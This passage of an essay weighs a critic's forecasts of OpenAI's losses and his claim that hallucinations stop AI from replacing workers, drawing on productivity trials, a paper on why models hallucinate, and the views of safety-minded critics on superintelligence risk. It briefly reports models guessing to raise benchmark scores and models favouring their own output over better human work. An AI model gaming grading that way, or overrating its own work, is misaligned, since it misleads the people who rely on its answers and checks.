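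That is almost exactly Lockett's figure, and the Oracle contract implies nearly the same one. According to a news report quoted on the forum Hacker News, the $300 billion buys 4.5 gigawatts for roughly five years. That is $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year, or 27% of a $50 billion build cost. So 26% is about right for renting a data center full of new chips, though far too high for running one in the ordinary sense.

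The assumption about OpenAI's other costs distorts Lockett's forecast the most. Forty percent was a reasonable estimate of computing's share of costs in 2025, when OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion. That was half of OpenAI's total costs, but some of it was probably Microsoft's cut of OpenAI's revenue. Computing's share should rise as the data centers open, because other costs, such as legal staff, needn't grow as fast as computing. It seems to be rising already. Where's Your Ed At's *The OpenAI Bubble* reports that OpenAI meant to spend at least $50 billion on computing in 2026. At the current pace, that would be about 60% of its costs, leaving roughly $30 billion for everything else. For Lockett's forecast to hold, those other costs would have to reach $390 billion by 2029, and it is hard to see what OpenAI would spend that much on.

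If these other costs triple to $90 billion, data centers cost the full $260 billion and revenue is $125 billion, the loss in 2029 would be $225 billion. HSBC's estimate for the data centers was lower. Fortune (2025) reported it as $792 billion from late 2025 to 2030, including $620 billion in rent. That averages about $150 billion a year and would reduce the loss to $115 billion, though spending in 2029 would probably be above the average. Both losses are far below half a trillion dollars but larger than any OpenAI has forecast publicly or in the leaked documents. Those documents showed an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 and a profit by 2030.

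OpenAI's losses are also limited by how much money it can raise. Its funding round in early 2026 brought commitments of $122 billion, and the loss Lockett projects for 2029 would use up more than four rounds of that size. OpenAI would have to cancel or renegotiate contracts long before then.

OpenAI has already scaled back. Altman's plans had grown to $1.4 trillion by late 2025, but OpenAI later told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030, according to Think Intelligence's *OpenAI's Staggering Financial Blueprint*. Some of the difference is because the larger figure ran to 2033. Lockett's forecast for 2029 can't be checked for another three years, but the cut supports his more modest underlying point that OpenAI could not afford everything it had announced.

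By Zitron's tally, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle expected $748 billion of future revenue from signed contracts with OpenAI as of July 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, two and a half times what it was worth when Lockett wrote. To reach $125 billion of revenue in 2029, OpenAI needs to grow by about 36% a year from its pace at the end of September 2026, much more slowly than it had grown until then.

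## Whether the technology works: Lockett and the safety-minded critics

OpenAI's growth depends largely on how much work its models can take over from people. In his October 2025 article, Lockett argues that AI can't replace workers until hallucinations almost disappear, because until then a company has to pay somebody to check the output. He also argues that more data and computing power won't eliminate hallucinations. If both claims are right, the trillion dollars' worth of data centers OpenAI has ordered won't enable its models to replace workers.

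Lockett relies on an MIT report about companies' AI projects, a trial with software developers, and a paper by OpenAI researchers. He attributes the poor results in both the report and the trial to hallucinations.

### The MIT report on company pilots

For *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. They state in their summary that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return" from generative AI.

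The 95% comes from a chart about custom tools, which a company builds or buys for a particular job such as reviewing contracts. In it, 60% of organizations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had successfully put one into use. So the 95% includes the 40% that never looked into one, and about a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded. Fortune (2025) nevertheless reported the result as a share of pilots. The authors invited that reading by using the 5% in their summary both as a share of all organizations and as a share of pilots.

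They also defined success strictly. A tool counted only if users or executives said it had caused a marked and sustained change in productivity or profit, so one that saved everyone ten minutes a day might not qualify. The authors call the figures "directionally accurate". They did not find that most pilots made companies less productive. General chatbots such as ChatGPT did much better. 50% of organizations piloted them and 40% put them into use.

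Challapally and colleagues mostly blame tools that don't learn from feedback, forget what users have told them and fit badly into existing work. When they asked people what stopped pilots from spreading, unwillingness to adopt new tools ranked first and concern about output quality second. That concern could well include hallucinations, so Lockett's reading has some basis, but the authors list model quality among the "myths" about what holds AI back. Their diagnosis also deserves some suspicion, because they belong to Project NANDA, which develops infrastructure for AI agents, and they recommend agents that remember and learn.

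One of their findings counts directly against Lockett. Some companies were saving $2 million to $10 million a year by ending contracts with outside firms for customer service and document processing. The companies' own staff mostly kept their jobs, but people at the outside firms presumably lost that work.

### The developers who slowed down

The developer trial is narrower but much better evidence, because it assigned the use of AI at random. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran it for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one.

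Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. This is a reason to be wary of surveys in which workers estimate how much AI helps them.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Programmers were too optimistic about AI and so overused it. They also knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The fifth explanation, the AI's low reliability, is closest to Lockett's. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code.

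In the screen recordings the researchers analyzed, programmers using AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. On a job that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that is about 11 minutes. Programmers do lose time to checking, as Lockett says, but calling the problem hallucination uses the word too loosely. Much of the rejected code was clumsy, in the wrong place or in the wrong style, and code can have those faults without containing anything false.

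The result is also out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates are consistent with no effect. For example, the range for the returning group ran from 38% less time to 9% more.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off too. It calls the new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the gain.

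Self-reported gains are larger. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower estimates of the value AI added than any other group.

Records of what happens to code after it is written give Lockett better support. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. More code takes more reviewing, but that doesn't explain why each change caused more incidents. The rise in incidents per change suggests that teams were checking too little or that the code was worse.

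### Why language models hallucinate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucinations to how developers train and grade models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. The researchers prove that this stage leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true.

Their proof links writing to an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. A pretrained model gives every possible statement a probability, so one can use it as a judge by accepting statements above some threshold and rejecting the rest. If the model is a poor judge, it must also put a good deal of probability on false statements, and it will sometimes write them. In symbols:

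error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which is tiny for a question such as someone's birthday, with its 364 wrong answers. The last term, δ, is the model's calibration error, or how far its probabilities are from the actual frequencies. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, so a model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones.

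Birthdays are hard to predict because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. More text will repeat some of those facts, but it will also add new ones that appear only once. This part of the paper supports Lockett's claim about data.

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it useful and truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after this stage because of how models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". As on a multiple-choice exam, a model can raise its score by guessing but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

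They propose taking points off for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and "I don't know" scores zero. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − 3(1 − p) points from answering, or 4p − 3. This is above zero only when p is more than 75%. At 80% confidence the model gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and at 60% it loses 0.6. (The paper prints a penalty of two points for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives three.)

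OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row below applies the three-point penalty to OpenAI's figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, three-point penalty | −56 | −201 |

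The reckless model scores higher than the cautious one under ordinary grading but far lower with the penalty, under which even the cautious model would have scored better by answering nothing.

In the paper, Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have only been pretrained. They point out that a program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions it covers, say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. OpenAI does concede that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are impossible to answer.

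Lockett is therefore right that making models bigger is not a cure, but he is wrong if he means that there is no cure. Extra computation also helps with some errors. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step before answering, reliably gets such questions right. Kalai and colleagues warn that neither reasoning nor web search is a complete remedy, since ordinary grading still rewards guessing when both fail.

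Neither the paper nor OpenAI's summary compares the cost of models and people, so the claim that a person would be cheaper must be an inference by Lockett or a commentator. A related economic objection is reasonable, though. A model that says "I don't know" half the time makes fewer mistakes, but someone else still has to do that half of the work.

### How reliable AI has to be

By late 2026, AI was doing a great deal of valuable work but still making mistakes. That November, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

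An agent that fails more than half the time can still save labor if its work is quick to check. Suppose it succeeds at a three-hour task 46% of the time and its failed attempts are worth nothing. On average, it saves about 83 minutes of work per task, before counting the time a person spends writing the instructions and checking the result. If that takes half an hour, the company saves about 53 minutes. If checking takes two hours, having a person do the whole task would take less labor.

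The main flaw in Lockett's argument is that AI can reduce the number of people a company needs even if it still hallucinates, as long as the mistakes take little work to find. His argument is stronger against replacing everyone, because somebody still has to do the checking, and for work where an undetected mistake is very expensive.

His point about cost also has some merit. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models and may think a faster researcher is worth that much, but few employers would spend as much to speed up an office clerk.

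Mathematics suits AI well because proofs can be easy to check. If a model writes a proof in a formal language, a computer can verify every step and reject any hallucinated one. In December 2026 Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. A mathematician guided the team of AI agents that produced it. A computer checked the main theorems, according to Radar Digital. A month earlier, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Results like these, from systems that still hallucinate, are hard to reconcile with Lockett's theory.

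Software falls in between, since tests catch some mistakes but not all. The research group Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes that OpenAI accepted into the public code of its Codex agent between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated the human time, so the estimates are rough.

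The models do worse on judgment, which is harder to check. In November 2026 Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for using AI to check work.

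Lockett could fairly cite this result as evidence that AI can't yet replace Epoch's staff. But most of these weaknesses are not hallucinations, so a model that stopped inventing facts could still write a dull report that misses the point.

### Critics who expect the technology to work

Safety-minded critics expect AI to become powerful and dangerous, and they criticize AI companies for that reason. They often distrust Altman and Musk as much as Lockett does, but they take predictions of superintelligence as warnings.

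Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are among the most pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Their concern was with future systems, though, and they agreed with Lockett about the products then on sale. "Today's AIs still feel shallow, in some deep sense that's hard to describe," they wrote of AI systems in early 2025. They thought limitations such as the inability to form new long-term memories had kept those systems from doing much scientific research or replacing many workers.

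In 2025, Lockett and these two authors could thus agree that a chatbot was overrated and still disagree completely about the next ten years. AI's mathematical results in 2026 have since made part of the two authors' description out of date, because AI has become more capable, as they feared.

Malo Bourgon, who runs the same institute, discussed executives' motives on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said he didn't know "what's in their heart". When the host asked for the cynical explanation, he replied that controlling a superintelligence would "make you enormously powerful", though he questioned whether anyone could control one. This differs from Lockett's cynicism because an executive who wants power over the world needs the technology to work, whereas one who wants to profit from a rising share price does not.

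Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, until he resigned in 2024. The writer Andrew Doyle quotes Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike objected that OpenAI took too little care with technology he considered dangerous.

Some of these critics no longer listen to Altman. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What's going on with OpenAI's messaging* calls his "incoherent promises" too baffling to take literally and recommends looking only at what OpenAI does. It argues that OpenAI's actions are those of an ordinary fast-growing startup that doesn't find AI especially frightening.

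### The charge that danger is marketing

That observation also supports the view that talk of AI danger is advertising. A company that warns its product might end the world is telling investors how powerful the product is. If its executives believed the warning, we would expect them to slow down. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and incorporated xAI that same month.

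Warnings can also help a company with lawmakers. At his Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman proposed that the government license the most powerful AI models. A large company can afford a licensing process more easily than a small rival. Discussing extinction also leaves senators less time for errors, copyright or electricity bills.

The critics' best reply is that many of those giving the warnings have nothing to sell. Yudkowsky was writing about the danger years before OpenAI existed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, left Google in 2023. According to Doyle, he later put the odds that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares called the industry's products shallow and want governments to ban what it is trying to build, so their warnings are unlikely to be marketing.

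These critics are not fully independent. The institute depends on donations, books about extinction sell, and Leike later joined Anthropic, which both warns about AI and sells it. But these interests are much smaller than an executive's, and they can't explain why people with very different employers reached similar conclusions.

The charge is more convincing without the accusation of bad faith. Yudkowsky may be sincere and still help OpenAI raise money, because an investor who hears that AI could overpower humanity may conclude that it could also do commercial work, such as handling customer calls. That would be an unfortunate effect of the warnings, but it has no bearing on whether they are true.

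### What governments and investors should do

Lockett does not appear to have published a view on existential risk, the possibility that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Readers can't infer one from his doubts about OpenAI's products, as the example of Yudkowsky and Soares shows.

Investors who accept Lockett's argument would avoid OpenAI and suppliers that depend on its contracts. Governments that accept it would refuse to rescue the company and would not plan for mass unemployment based on an executive's forecast.

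Safety-minded critics want governments to do far more. In The Last Invention's podcast episode *The AI Doomers* (2025), Soares and Connor Leahy, another safety researcher, argue for an international ban on developing superintelligence. Under such a ban, investors would lose much of what they have paid for, even if the technology worked exactly as Altman promised. If the critics are wrong about the danger, everyone else would lose the medicines and discoveries the banned systems might have produced. But governments will have few rules in place when powerful systems arrive if Lockett's readers are wrong about the technology.

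*OpenAI defected, but we can take honest actions*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines the two positions. It describes OpenAI's business model as failing and suggests that deep cuts at the company could set off a crash across the industry. Its author would use that period of weakness to pass laws restricting the training of ever larger models. The timing matters because whoever bought the data centers cheaply after a crash could go on training models.
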